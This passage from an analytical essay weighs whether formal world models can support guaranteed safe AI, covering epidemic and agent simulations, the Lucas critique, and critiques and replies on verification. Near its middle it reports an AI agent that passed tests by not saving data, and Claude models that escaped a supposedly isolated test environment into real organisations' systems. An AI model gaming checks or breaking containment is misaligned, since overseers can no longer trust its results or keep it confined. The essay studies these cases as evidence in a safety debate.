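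Both multipliers are based on a human cell the size of the bacterium, which is about 400 nanometres across. A red blood cell, among the smallest in the body, has roughly 2,700 times the volume. Finer detail would widen the gap further. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model of the same bacterium built from particles that each stand for a small group of atoms. To keep the work tractable, the model cell has half the usual diameter, and so an eighth of the volume.

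The whole-body figure therefore underestimates what full simulation would require. It applies only to specifications that depend on the whole body, and a rule against making any pathogen on a fixed list is not one of them.

### An epidemic in 324 million people

Epidemic models include people, though in a very simplified form. *Epicast 2.0* (Alexander, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the United States with about 324 million simulated people. Each has 25 attributes, such as age, household income and industry of employment, which makes 8.1 billion values in total. Most of these stay fixed during a run, so the changing part of the state is much smaller. The simulated people live in communities of about 2,000 and alternate between home and work or school in 12-hour steps. The longest national runs cover 540 days, or 1,080 steps.

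At each step, a healthy agent becomes infected with probability

P = 1 − ∏(1 − p·Xⱼ),

where the product runs over every infectious contact j. The number p describes how transmissible the disease is, and Xⱼ depends on how close the contact is. For two adults in the same household, X is 0.4. If one of them is ill and p is 0.06, the other has a 2.4% chance of catching the disease from this household contact at each step, and about a 25% chance over 12 shared steps. Raising p to 0.08 lifts the chance over 12 steps to about 32%.

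That modest difference between two people has a very large effect across a country. Alexander and colleagues simulated the same outbreak with both values and no countermeasures. The disease infected 4.5% of the population with p at 0.06 and 24.8% with p at 0.08. If p were known only to within this range, a verifier would have to allow for any outcome from 4.5% to 24.8%. Early in a real epidemic, scientists may know p even less precisely.

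Epicast is a tool for exploring scenarios, and its developers give no forecast error. Actual forecasts are well documented for influenza. About 30 teams send weekly predictions of hospital admissions to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which combines them into one. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, checked three seasons of these combined forecasts, made up to three weeks ahead. If the stated uncertainty were right, the 95% intervals would contain 95% of the actual national figures. They contained 81%, 91% and 92% in the three seasons. The average error was between 2,900 and 4,100 admissions a week.

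These forecasts are useful and clearly beat a baseline that projects the previous week's figure forward. But a sound model has to contain every real outcome, and here between 8% and 19% of outcomes fell outside intervals meant to contain 95% of them. According to *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, epidemiologists generally accept that accuracy drops rapidly beyond a month, partly because people change how much contact they have with each other.

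### Simulated societies

Agents in an epidemic model follow a few fixed rules. Since 2023, researchers have also built populations in which a language model decides what each agent does or says. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of these: AgentSociety, in which more than 10,000 agents travel, work and spend money in a simulated city, and OASIS, which has up to a million agents but calls the language model for only some of their actions. The largest reported population is in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), where a billion agents play trust games and spread opinions. To reach that number, its developers used smaller models, trained to imitate the language model, for many of the decisions.

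Cost is a smaller obstacle here than for the body. *SocioVerse2* (2026) reports about 275,000 model calls for 19,235 agents over 15 steps, roughly one call per agent per step. Modeling one decision a day for each of the world's 8 billion people for a year would take about ten million times as many calls. If a call cost a tenth of a cent, the bill would be around $3 billion, which a government or a large technology company could pay.

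The harder problem is whether the agents behave like people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary (2025)* reviews 21 of these simulations. Most compare the agents' average behaviour with that of real people. Fewer compare the spread, and those that do usually find that the agents vary less than people. This matters for safety because harm often comes from a small number of unusual people, and a simulation with a correct average can leave them out. *SocioVerse2* adds that language models may over-represent English-speaking and Western views. Its roughly one billion personas are synthetic, and the simulation has to reweight them to match the makeup of a real population. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, OASIS reproduces polarisation and herd behaviour, but the language models' training data probably describe both at length, so the agents may be repeating those descriptions.

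Economists have worked with simpler agents for longer. In 2023, Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published an agent-based model of the economy of Austria, which has about nine million people. It was the first model of its kind to compete with standard macroeconomic models at forecasting, and it predicts totals such as output and inflation up to three years ahead. Matching the standard models is a modest test, since they have often failed to predict recessions.

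The number of agents alone is no longer much of a limit. In *TeraAgent*, Breitwieser, Hesam and colleagues (2025) simulated 501.51 billion simple agents, about 60 for every living person, on 84,096 processor cores. They did this to test the software's capacity and do not present the run as a model of any society. They point out that the computation required also depends on how complicated each agent's behaviour is.

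### Learned simulators

Another approach is to train a neural network on video to generate what happens next. Google DeepMind announced one such system, Genie 3, in August 2025. It produces a scene from a text description, and a user can move through it. The scene runs at 24 frames a second, with about 2.8 million colour values in each frame. The company reported that a scene stays consistent for a few minutes and that the system can reproduce details from up to about a minute earlier. Google opened a version to subscribers in January 2026 and limited each session to 60 seconds.

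A simulated world can be consistent without being accurate. A wall that is still there when the user looks back is evidence of consistency, but it may not correspond to a real wall. DeepMind listed accurate copies of real places and interactions between several independent agents among the things Genie 3 could not yet do well. The simulator is also hard to verify because the rules of its world are spread across the network's weights, so engineers cannot read them as equations and check what is missing.

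### Eight billion yes-or-no answers

A world model can also be measured by its number of possible states. Suppose a model has one yes-or-no variable for each of 8 billion people, such as whether they believe a certain rumour. It then has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. No computer could list them all, and describing a real person would take far more than one variable.

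As with the states of a circuit, the figure is a poor measure of difficulty. Any single combination takes up one gigabyte. If people made up their minds independently, a verifier could split the task into 8 billion tiny problems, one per person. If everyone followed the same rule, and only the total number of believers mattered, the model would need just 8,000,000,001 states, one for each possible total.

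How people influence one another matters much more. Suppose each person's answer depends on those of 100 acquaintances. If it depends only on how many of them believe the rumour, a table with 101 entries describes the rule. If it can depend on exactly which ones do, the table needs 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰, for each person. The number of people and the number of joint states are the same in both cases. The heated block was similarly manageable because all its points follow the same simple rule. Human influence probably falls between these extremes, but nobody has a rule for it that is known to be right.

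### Laws and starting points that nobody knows

A model can also be incomplete in ways that a larger computer would not fix. JCVI-syn3A is one of the simplest living things, yet Thornburg and colleagues report that the function of 87 of its 452 protein-coding genes is unclear. Some reactions in their model have no known gene, so they assumed that uncharacterised proteins carry them out. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* states that the role of about 15% of the genes in JCVI-syn3.0, an even smaller relative, is unknown, although the cell needs nearly all of them to grow normally.

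An over-approximation can allow for an unmeasured rate by giving it a wide range, as the braking car's model did for its brakes. A protein whose function is unknown is harder to allow for, because there is no equation in which to put the range.

Measurements of starting conditions are often missing too. Thornburg and colleagues had no absolute measurements of the small molecules inside their bacterium, so they scaled most of the concentrations from *E. coli*, which has about ten times as many genes. Alexander and colleagues estimated how many Americans were already immune to COVID-19 in March 2020 by multiplying the number of reported cases by four, to allow for unrecorded infections. Both choices are reasonable for a prediction, but in a proof they would be unproved assumptions.

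### People who respond to the model

People, unlike molecules, can change their behaviour in response to a published model of it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas showed why this undermines many predictions about policy, an argument now called the Lucas critique. A model fitted to past data describes how people behaved under past policies. That behaviour depended partly on their expectations, which a new policy changes, so the fitted relationship can break down when a government tries to use it.

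A simplified example shows how. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation:

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ),

where u is unemployment, π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation, all in per cent. For years people expect inflation of 2%. An economist who looks at the data from those years finds the relationship u = 6 − 0.5π, which fits perfectly, and concludes that inflation of 4% would cut unemployment to 4%. The government adopts this policy. Unemployment does fall to 4% at first, but soon people expect inflation of 4%, and unemployment returns to 5%. More data from the old period would not have revealed the mistake.

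Lucas's remedy was to model how people form expectations and make decisions, not only the pattern that results. That makes a model larger and requires knowledge of people's motives, which is hard to get. Leaving out such decisions could change the results of an epidemic model like Epicast. In one Epicast scenario for New Mexico, the authorities close schools and half of all workplaces during an outbreak. The disease infects 7.2% of the population if the restrictions stay in place and 36.1% if they end on day 180, because a second wave follows about six months later. The model's agents don't become more careful as that wave grows. Alexander and colleagues leave differences in risk perception and policies that respond to case numbers for future work.

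The same problem affects safety guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that has driven a million miles safely. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the record no longer shows that the car is safe. A proof can fail in the same way. Suppose the braking car's engineers assume in their proof that other drivers never cut in less than 40 m ahead. Once drivers learn that the car always brakes for them, some begin to cut in at 20 m.

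Engineers choose a set S of human behaviours and verify a controller C against all of them. Once C is deployed, people respond to it, and their behaviour falls in a new set R(C). The guarantee still holds only if R(C) lies inside S, but the engineers cannot observe R(C) before they deploy C. If they enlarge S to include R(C), they may need a more cautious controller, and people may respond differently to that one. For example, longer gaps in front of a car encourage more drivers to cut in.

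An AI system that talks to people strengthens this effect, because its outputs affect what people believe and do. Some of those people will try to defeat its safeguards by searching for behaviour outside S, so past frequencies are a poor guide to how often such behaviour will occur.

### Actions that nobody foresaw

A language model's set of possible outputs is easy to define. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts that are 1,000 tokens long. That is far too many to list, but a formal model can describe the whole set in one line. The effects of these texts are the difficult part to model, because the same text could be a joke, a working computer virus or an instruction to a bank, depending on who receives it.

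A model can represent an effect only if it has a variable for it. Users of Epicast can change work, school, social contact and travel. Suppose an AI system spread a rumour that led sick people to hide their symptoms and go to work. A modeller who had thought of this could lower the probability that sick agents stay at home. But if the same rumour caused a run on the banks, Epicast could not represent it, because it has no banks. Its output would leave out the bank run and still look just as precise.

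The models could be joined so that an epidemic can affect an economy and an economy can affect the food supply. Klocke and colleagues joined models of physical systems, which took careful engineering even though physicists know how water, energy and carbon pass between air, sea and land. Nobody has comparable equations for how a rumour causes a bank run. A joined model would also leave out any effect that is missing from all of its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations, and advise developers to assume that conditions will change after deployment.

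### The gap under different measures

The size of the gap depends on which models are compared. The largest atmosphere model has 1.4 trillion variables, about 10¹¹ times as many as a typical nonlinear benchmark for verification tools, which has about ten. But the epidemic model of the United States has only eight times as many variables as the billion-variable heated block. A large number of variables therefore does not by itself rule out a proof, and the important differences are in nonlinearity and uncertainty.

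The number of variables also depends on how a modeller chooses to describe a system, as the block's mesh showed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, Ammann aims for a modelling language that does not require a finite number of dimensions. If that language works, the number of variables would become even less informative as a measure of scale. Ammann also expects to need formal models and proofs several orders of magnitude larger than any so far.

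The table's computing figures somewhat understate the gap because they compare processor cores with GPUs, which are considerably faster. Only the last row compares a model with the world, and no improvement in verification methods would change it.

| Measure | Largest verified system | Predictive model or estimate | Ratio | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables, against nonlinear systems | 72 (about 10 in a typical benchmark) | 1.4 trillion (atmosphere) | 2 × 10¹⁰ (10¹¹) | Today's methods cannot handle a realistic world model |
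| Variables, against linear systems | 1 billion | 8.1 billion (epidemic) to 1.4 trillion (atmosphere) | 8 to 1,400 | The number of variables alone rules out a proof |
| Uncertain starting values | A few dozen (nonlinear), 22 million (linear) | 8.9 billion (one weather forecast) | About 10⁸ (nonlinear), 400 (linear) | A proof cannot cover everything that nobody has measured |
| Joint discrete states | More than 10¹²⁰ | 10 to the power of 2.4 billion (one answer per person) | Exponent 20 million times larger | No computer can list every case |
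| Horizon | 200 minutes (spacecraft), unlimited with an invariant | 540 days (epidemic) | 4,000, or no gap | A guarantee cannot last long enough |
| Computing | About 1,200 core-hours | 1.2 million GPU-hours (Earth, one year) to 1.6 × 10²⁰ (body, three years) | 10³ to 10¹⁷ | Nobody can afford to run the model |
| Real outcomes inside the stated range | All outcomes, if the model is right | 81–92% (influenza, 95% intervals, up to three weeks) | Not a ratio | A proof about the model may not hold in the world |

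## The case that the gap cannot be closed

Sceptics of guaranteed safe AI mainly object that a proof is about a model, and that nobody can show the model fits the world well enough. They rarely rest their case on the number of variables. Some think it is impossible in principle to show that a model fits well enough. Others think it would cost more than anyone could foreseeably pay, or would come too late to help with the AI systems now being built. Each claim needs different evidence, and critics often move between them.

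### Dickson's argument

Andrew Dickson published one of the most detailed critiques in 2024. Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, quotes and answers it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Dickson's argument has four premises:

1. Proofs are about symbols. They reach the physical world only through a model, and models of the physical world are approximate.
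2. The most serious AI threats, such as new viruses and mass misinformation, involve human bodies, minds and societies, which are too complex to model precisely.
3. Even a precise model needs a starting state, and nobody can measure one in enough detail.
4. A proof describes a design, and does not show that the machine in front of you matches it.

Dickson concludes that formal verification will not give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, and expects any decisive help from AI to arrive too late.

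The premise about complexity relies partly on how far today's single-cell simulations are from simulating a whole body. On starting states, Dickson cites a fragment of human brain that scientists at Google finished mapping in 2024. The fragment was about a millionth of a brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes and would still show only the brain's structure, not its activity.

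Ammann replies that only an exact prediction needs a complete starting state. A model can instead start from a range of states, as the model of the braking car did. That is correct, but the range has to be narrow enough to separate safe outcomes from unsafe ones. Critics doubt that sound ranges for people or societies would be that narrow.

### The Perseverance lander

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the lander's software. According to Dickson, the tool guaranteed that the software would run as designed and not fail because of bugs in its code. The guarantee did not cover the physical process of landing, or even a short circuit in the lander's computer.

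Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that, according to one analysis, software errors account for about 20% of the total risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

The example shows how little a software proof covers, but it doesn't show that a landing can't be verified. Verification tools already handle the motion of a spacecraft approaching another craft, and engineers could model a descent in a similar way, with ranges for wind and engine thrust. Dickson also writes that no engineered system has a formal guarantee of the kind advocates want. This is true of unconditional guarantees, but some systems do have conditional ones. For example, the proofs for aircraft collision avoidance hold if the aircraft fly as the model assumes.

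### Whether the proof describes this machine

A buyer who receives a DNA synthesiser with a safety proof still has to know that its circuits match the proof and contain no manufacturing defects or hidden backdoors. Dickson argues that checking this might require taking the machine apart, and that giving inspectors such access would create security risks. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine it runs on.

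Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who favours formal proofs, gives a good example of the problem in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a proposal he wrote with Ben Goldhaber. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. An attacker can use this to break the security of software that has no bugs. Omohundro proposes extending the formal model to include the chip's electromagnetic and material physics, which makes the model larger.

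Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, which can tie a proof to a particular system and reveal later changes. This works only if the authenticating hardware is itself secure against tampering, so people must still trust some hardware, though less of it. The runtime monitors that Platzer describes need no inspection, but they could not detect an inactive backdoor until someone used it. These remedies are partial, but they suggest that the obstacle is the cost of inspection rather than an impossibility.

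### What nobody knew to include

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one tool among several. But the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. For example, scientists recently found RNA in the human gut whose function nobody understands. A faster computer would not have helped earlier modellers include this RNA in a model of the body, because they did not know it existed.

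Hatfield-Dodds says a world model therefore does not solve the safety problem, and that "you've just moved it around a bit". Developers must now show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, that is, listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or would not happen.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith raised the same worry decades earlier in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). In 1960, an American early-warning system had reported a massive Soviet missile attack after its radar detected the rising moon. Smith asked what it would have meant to prove that system correct. Nobody had thought of the moon when specifying how the system should behave, so a program could have met its specification and still raised the alarm.

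*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) turns this worry into a general argument about software written by AI agents. Developers might prove that a program meets its requirements in every situation that a model M allows, but to certify M itself, they must show that it omits nothing that matters. They cannot show this by reasoning inside M. Comparing M with a fuller description of the world raises the same question about that description, which is also a model. Real-world tests cover only the conditions present at the time, and many important conditions are too rare, slow or dangerous to test. The world also changes after testing, partly in response to the software.

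Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The agent made the program about six times faster by not saving the data. The test values were predictable, so the program regenerated them when asked and passed every correctness test. In another case, Anthropic's Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. In three of 141,006 runs, they got out through a misconfiguration and entered the real systems of three organisations. A safety proof that assumed isolation would not have applied to those runs.

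Krentsel and colleagues limit their claim to open and changing systems. It does not cover an 8-bit adder, which has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. Engineers can list them all and be certain that none is missing. That certainty covers only the arithmetic, because a claim about the adder's timing or heat tolerance would need a larger model.

Krentsel and colleagues' argument that the gap cannot be closed in principle is sound, but it rules out only certainty. The same is true of a similar claim by Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Ammann quotes: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". Neither establishes how small the remaining risk could become, and Krentsel and colleagues recommend narrowing the gap with evidence from deployment.

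Science and engineering already rely on models that nobody can certify. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson points out that Newton, too, proved theorems about a mathematical model, which people then tested against the world. That model could fail tomorrow, as could any scientific theory. Testing does not remove the need for a model, because without one, as *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes, a test shows nothing beyond the cases tried. Threat modelling also rests on beliefs about the world, and Ammann argues that under guaranteed safe AI these beliefs are at least written down where others can check them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) accepts that simulation can never match reality completely, but recommends combining learned world models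 with formal verification.

The comparison with physics supports the advocates' case only for models that have been similarly tested. Newton's laws passed centuries of tests on planets and projectiles, but models of societies have no such record. A model can also be well-formed without being accurate. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), 134 of 135 AI-written models of games passed mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference.

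### Accidents in which no part fails

Systems engineers object to proving safety one component at a time. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander. Investigators concluded that the landing legs had most likely produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which the software treated as touchdown, shutting off the engines about 40 m above the ground. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, uses this case in *Engineering a Safer World* because no part had failed. The legs behaved normally and the software followed its written requirements, so a proof that the software met them would have succeeded.

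Leveson considers safety a property of the whole system, including operators, managers and regulators as well as the machine. The blogger egdaylight quotes a column in which Leveson writes that nearly all accidents involving software "stem from unsafe requirements" and that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

Hatfield-Dodds applies this view to AI in a comment on *Provably Safe AI*, and proposes the exercise of writing a world model and a safety specification for a biology lab that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies both gene editing and pandemic risks. The same experiment could be useful or dangerous depending on who does it, how they contain it and what they publish, and a model of the lab's equipment would leave out all of these factors.

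A verifier might have caught the Mars Polar Lander's fault if its model had included the legs and their sensors. Proofs can therefore still be useful under the systems view, but they need a larger model, and much of what must be added is human behaviour, for which nobody has reliable equations.

### New theorems about verifiers

Since 2025 several researchers have published formal limits on verifying AI. Most of these results concern the AI system or the programs it writes, and they would hold even with a perfect understanding of the world.

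Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and must decide whether each will ever perform a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe. One program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is true. A method that could certify every safe program would also identify every program that runs forever, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no method can do that.

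A time limit of T steps removes this obstacle, because the gatekeeper can run each program for T steps and observe what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take roughly T steps on some programs. A gatekeeper can also avoid the problem by admitting only programs that come with a checkable proof, but it will then reject some safe ones.

Guaranteed safe AI can use the second approach. Omohundro's version lets an AI system run any computation but blocks any action without a valid proof of safety. Ammann likewise says the aim is not to verify the weights of large AI models. The halting problem therefore does not rule out the design, though it means the design will sometimes block safe actions.

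Pérez-Acle also tested how often the hard cases arise. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of those that could be classified were unsafe, and running the programs for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. But each of the quicker checkers failed on the program written to defeat it, which matters if the AI system writing the programs is untrustworthy.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, proves under standard assumptions that no verifier of neural networks can at once be sound, be fast and approve every well-behaved network over an unlimited range of inputs. In a small demonstration, a fast and sound method certified one trained network on 49% of its intended safe region but reached no verdict on larger regions. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends such limits to AI systems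 that rewrite themselves, showing that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a system certified as safe will remain safe after its next change. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds a limit on verification that no amount of computing power removes.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025), which bears more directly on world models, argues that the safety rules for the real world are too numerous and complex to fit into any feasible AI system. That would make a complete specification hard to write, but a narrow one needs only a few of those rules.

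None of these theorems shows how well a model can match the world. Pérez-Acle points out that the forbidden operation in the proof is a specified event, "not a model of harm". The recent sceptical argument most directly relevant to world models is by Krentsel and colleagues, and it uses no theorem about computation.

### Guarantees that allow some failures

Dickson writes that advocates hope to guarantee "failure rates of 0%". Dalrymple and colleagues do not require this, since their 2024 framework also accepts an upper limit on the probability of harm. Commenters made this point soon after Dickson's critique appeared, and one complained that the critique attacked stronger proposals than those in the framework. The more absolute language comes mainly from a 2023 paper by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark. Ammann calls the choice between complete certainty and mere estimates a false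 one. For example, a proof could establish that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C.

Dickson replied that a 1% chance of producing a bioweapon is not a useful guarantee, and that guarantees against an adversary must be very close to certain. Suppose a model is wrong in one situation in a million. Over 10,000 ordinary uses, the chance of meeting such a situation is about 1%. An attacker who can try three million random situations in a simulator has about a 95% chance of finding one, and can then use it deliberately. Omohundro agrees that ordinary probabilities are not enough when an adversary can influence the variables that look random. The objection about zero failures is therefore wrong about the framework, but a weaker version of it holds for the most dangerous applications.

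Dickson also suspects that a model good enough for 50% confidence would take nearly as much work as one good enough for near certainty, since either seems hard to get without very detailed simulations.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds argues that advocates who plan to monitor deployed systems cannot really believe they have a guarantee. But the guarantee always depended on the model being accurate, and the monitor checks whether it still is.

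### Too expensive, or too late

Hatfield-Dodds mainly argues that the gap is impractical to close, calling the problems of defining a world model and a specification "in-practice-fatal". In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving DNA sequences safe for humans would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The figure is rhetorical. Omohundro says the proposal was only to check sequences against an approved list.

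To show that modelling a threat would take too many resources, a critic would have to show that even the least demanding adequate model would. Estimates for the most detailed model don't settle this, and nobody has calculated the minimum needed to model any major AI threat. Hatfield-Dodds makes the better-supported complaint that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but powerful general AI when they explain why the work matters. Ammann partly agrees, accepting that the approach does not suit chatbots because natural language is too open.

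Dickson predicts failure only "in the near-term", although the premise that proofs concern symbols would hold forever. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* also makes a claim about time, estimating that the proposal would need at least a five-to-ten-year effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI assistance. That would be too slow if superhuman AI arrived in 2028 or 2029, as the forecast that Goldhaber and Omohundro cite suggested.

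Testing this claim requires forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive and how quickly people can build and install verified systems. Omohundro replied that AI would do most of the work. The commenter accepted this, but still expected delays in persuading people to change how they work and in replacing existing infrastructure, especially physical equipment. Even if an AI tool could write a verified controller for an industrial process in an afternoon, as Goldhaber and Omohundro imagine, someone would still have to install it in every plant.

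## The case that the gap can be closed

Few advocates of guaranteed safe AI propose to build the most detailed world model anyone could want, such as a simulation of a whole human body, although critics tend to estimate what such a model would require. Some advocates would derive their models from the laws of physics, while others would settle for cautious models of a few chosen settings. Evidence that one of these plans is feasible may not show that the other is.

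### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if developers built it successfully. The definitions below are theirs, but most of the examples are only illustrations.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | A chatbot whose developers only test its answers |
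| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | A simulator trained on video, such as Genie 3 |
| 2 | A trained network that generates many causal models. People test whether it gives enough weight to models that humans have made | A network that weighs up theories of how a disease spreads, including epidemiologists' own |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full | An epidemic model that an AI writes and epidemiologists check line by line |
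| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics | A model of a memory chip that provably covers every electrical disturbance those laws allow |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | A theorem-proving AI that may output only valid proofs |

The ranking doesn't account for feasibility. Level 5 offers the most safety because its requirement, like the validity of a proof, doesn't depend on any facts about the world. Few requirements that people care about are like that. Even with a valid proof, whether publishing it helps someone break a bank's encryption depends on facts about the world.

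Dalrymple and colleagues place the hand-written models that engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars at Level 4 or 5, which seems generous. The engineers of the braking car would have measured its braking limits on a test track rather than deriving them from fundamental physics, so by the paper's definitions their model belongs at Level 3.

A single system can combine several levels of rigour. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that developers might achieve Level 5 for a machine's sensors but will not be able to do so for social phenomena. A guarantee that depends on both can therefore be no more rigorous than the part that covers social phenomena.

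Their eight sample applications differ just as widely. An AI that translates programs between programming languages needs a world model that describes only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. An AI that diagnoses patients needs a model of human physiology and disease, and one that plans geoengineering needs a model of the climate. Success with the program translator would be little evidence about the other two.

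### Redesigning the world so that proofs are possible

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest claim, that people can precisely model the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems and set exact limits on what actions can occur. Both later co-wrote the 2024 paper, which calls models grounded in physics a "very ambitious" option, so the two positions overlap.

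They would redesign today's dangerous machines so that secure hardware checks a proof before each action, rather than try to model the machines as they are. In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their proposal, the design AI, the computer chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety before acting.

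These checks would need models of very different sizes. Ensuring that a chip runs only certified programs requires a model of the chip. Ensuring that a design AI releases only molecules "provably safe for humans" requires a model of the human body, or at least of every way a molecule could harm one. But an attacker has to pass all the checks, so the ones that need only small models might be enough to stop an attack, if the attacker cannot find unprotected machines elsewhere.

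Omohundro also argues that a long-lasting guarantee doesn't need a long simulation, because an invariant can take its place. For example, the total energy of a weight on an ideal spring stays constant, which limits how far the weight can move. A commenter doubted that complex neural networks have such neat invariants. Omohundro agreed that predicting an intelligent system in detail is probably hard, but hopes to prove that it stays within set limits.

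### Is the physics of everyday life complete?

Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replies that physics does have one, citing the physicist Sean Carroll's paper *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). Carroll's argument concerns effective field theories, which describe nature accurately up to some energy even if nobody knows what happens above it. Each theory specifies its own domain, so physicists can trust it within that domain once they have tested it there. Carroll argues that the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity, covers everything in everyday life. By Omohundro's account, it holds for energies up to at least 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than ten.

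This answers part of an older objection. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. If Carroll is right, any better theory will have to make almost the same predictions within the tested domain, just as relativity agrees with Newton about slow-moving objects. Dalrymple and colleagues would also write the specification to require that the system stay within that domain.

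Goertzel also suspected that only an imaginary AI system requiring infeasible amounts of computation could have such a proof. Carroll's argument doesn't help with this problem, which is serious because an exact quantum description of n particles with two states each generally needs 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a drop of water contains over 10²¹ molecules.

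Carroll claims only that "one particular level in one limited regime is now understood", and accepts that this helps little with psychology or economics. *Four Big Questions with Pretty Good Answers*, an essay by a physicist, similarly argues that the laws of physics describe the basic interactions of ordinary matter remarkably completely, but that nobody will ever derive the mechanism of the cell cycle from them, even in principle. Thornburg and colleagues did simulate a cell cycle, but they relied heavily on laboratory measurements of cells.

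Tegmark and Omohundro suggest formalising the hierarchy of approximations that physicists already use, in which fluids consist of molecules, molecules of atoms, and so on. Each layer would need a proven limit on its error relative to the layer below. If a fluid model's temperature is always within 0.2 degrees of a molecular model's, and the molecular model's is always within 0.1 degrees of an atomic model's, then the fluid model is always within 0.3 degrees of the atomic one. A proof that the fluid model stays below 99 degrees would then show that the atomic model stays below 99.3.

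A commenter on Dickson's critique objected that physicists don't have such a hierarchy in usable form. They simplify differently for each application and often fit the simplifications to measurements of the larger system, and engineers overbuild machines to suppress effects they cannot model. Another commenter, who had worked on molecular simulations, replied that physicists usually know what each simplification leaves out and why that is acceptable, but probably agreed that formal verification would still struggle.

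Knowing roughly what a simplification omits does not prove a limit on the error, and researchers would still have to prove most of these limits. In chaotic systems, small errors also grow until the limits are too wide to use. The physics-based route therefore looks most promising for engineered parts such as memory chips, locks and sensors, where designers can choose materials and shapes that keep the errors small.

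### Cautious models of chosen settings

Dalrymple, Ammann and others mostly rely on a less demanding plan, which is to model one setting at a time, such as a power grid or a supply chain, and describe whatever they cannot predict as a range of possibilities. Ammann wants a modelling language that can represent uncertainty both with probabilities (Bayesian) and without them (Knightian).

Suppose weather records give probabilities for tomorrow's wind, but nobody knows whether a large factory will shut down. The model gives a 0.1% chance of a blackout if the factory runs and 0.3% if it closes. The guaranteed upper limit on the chance of a blackout is then 0.3%, and nobody has to guess how likely the factory is to close.

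This plan rests on three hopes. Abstraction would let a small model replace a large one by dropping detail that the specification doesn't need. Coarse bounds would let modellers give ranges instead of exact predictions and still rule out harm. AI assistance would make models and proofs easy enough to produce in large numbers. This is starting to happen for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes Claude proving security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. AI progress has also already changed the research programme that Dalrymple started and Ammann now directs. According to *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple by ARIA, the British agency that funds the programme, it stopped investing in specialised AI systems in order to broaden its modelling and verification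 tools.

These hopes need testing one at a time. Advocates also make three general arguments, which would apply whatever kind of model developers chose.

### Does a dangerous AI show that the world can be modelled?

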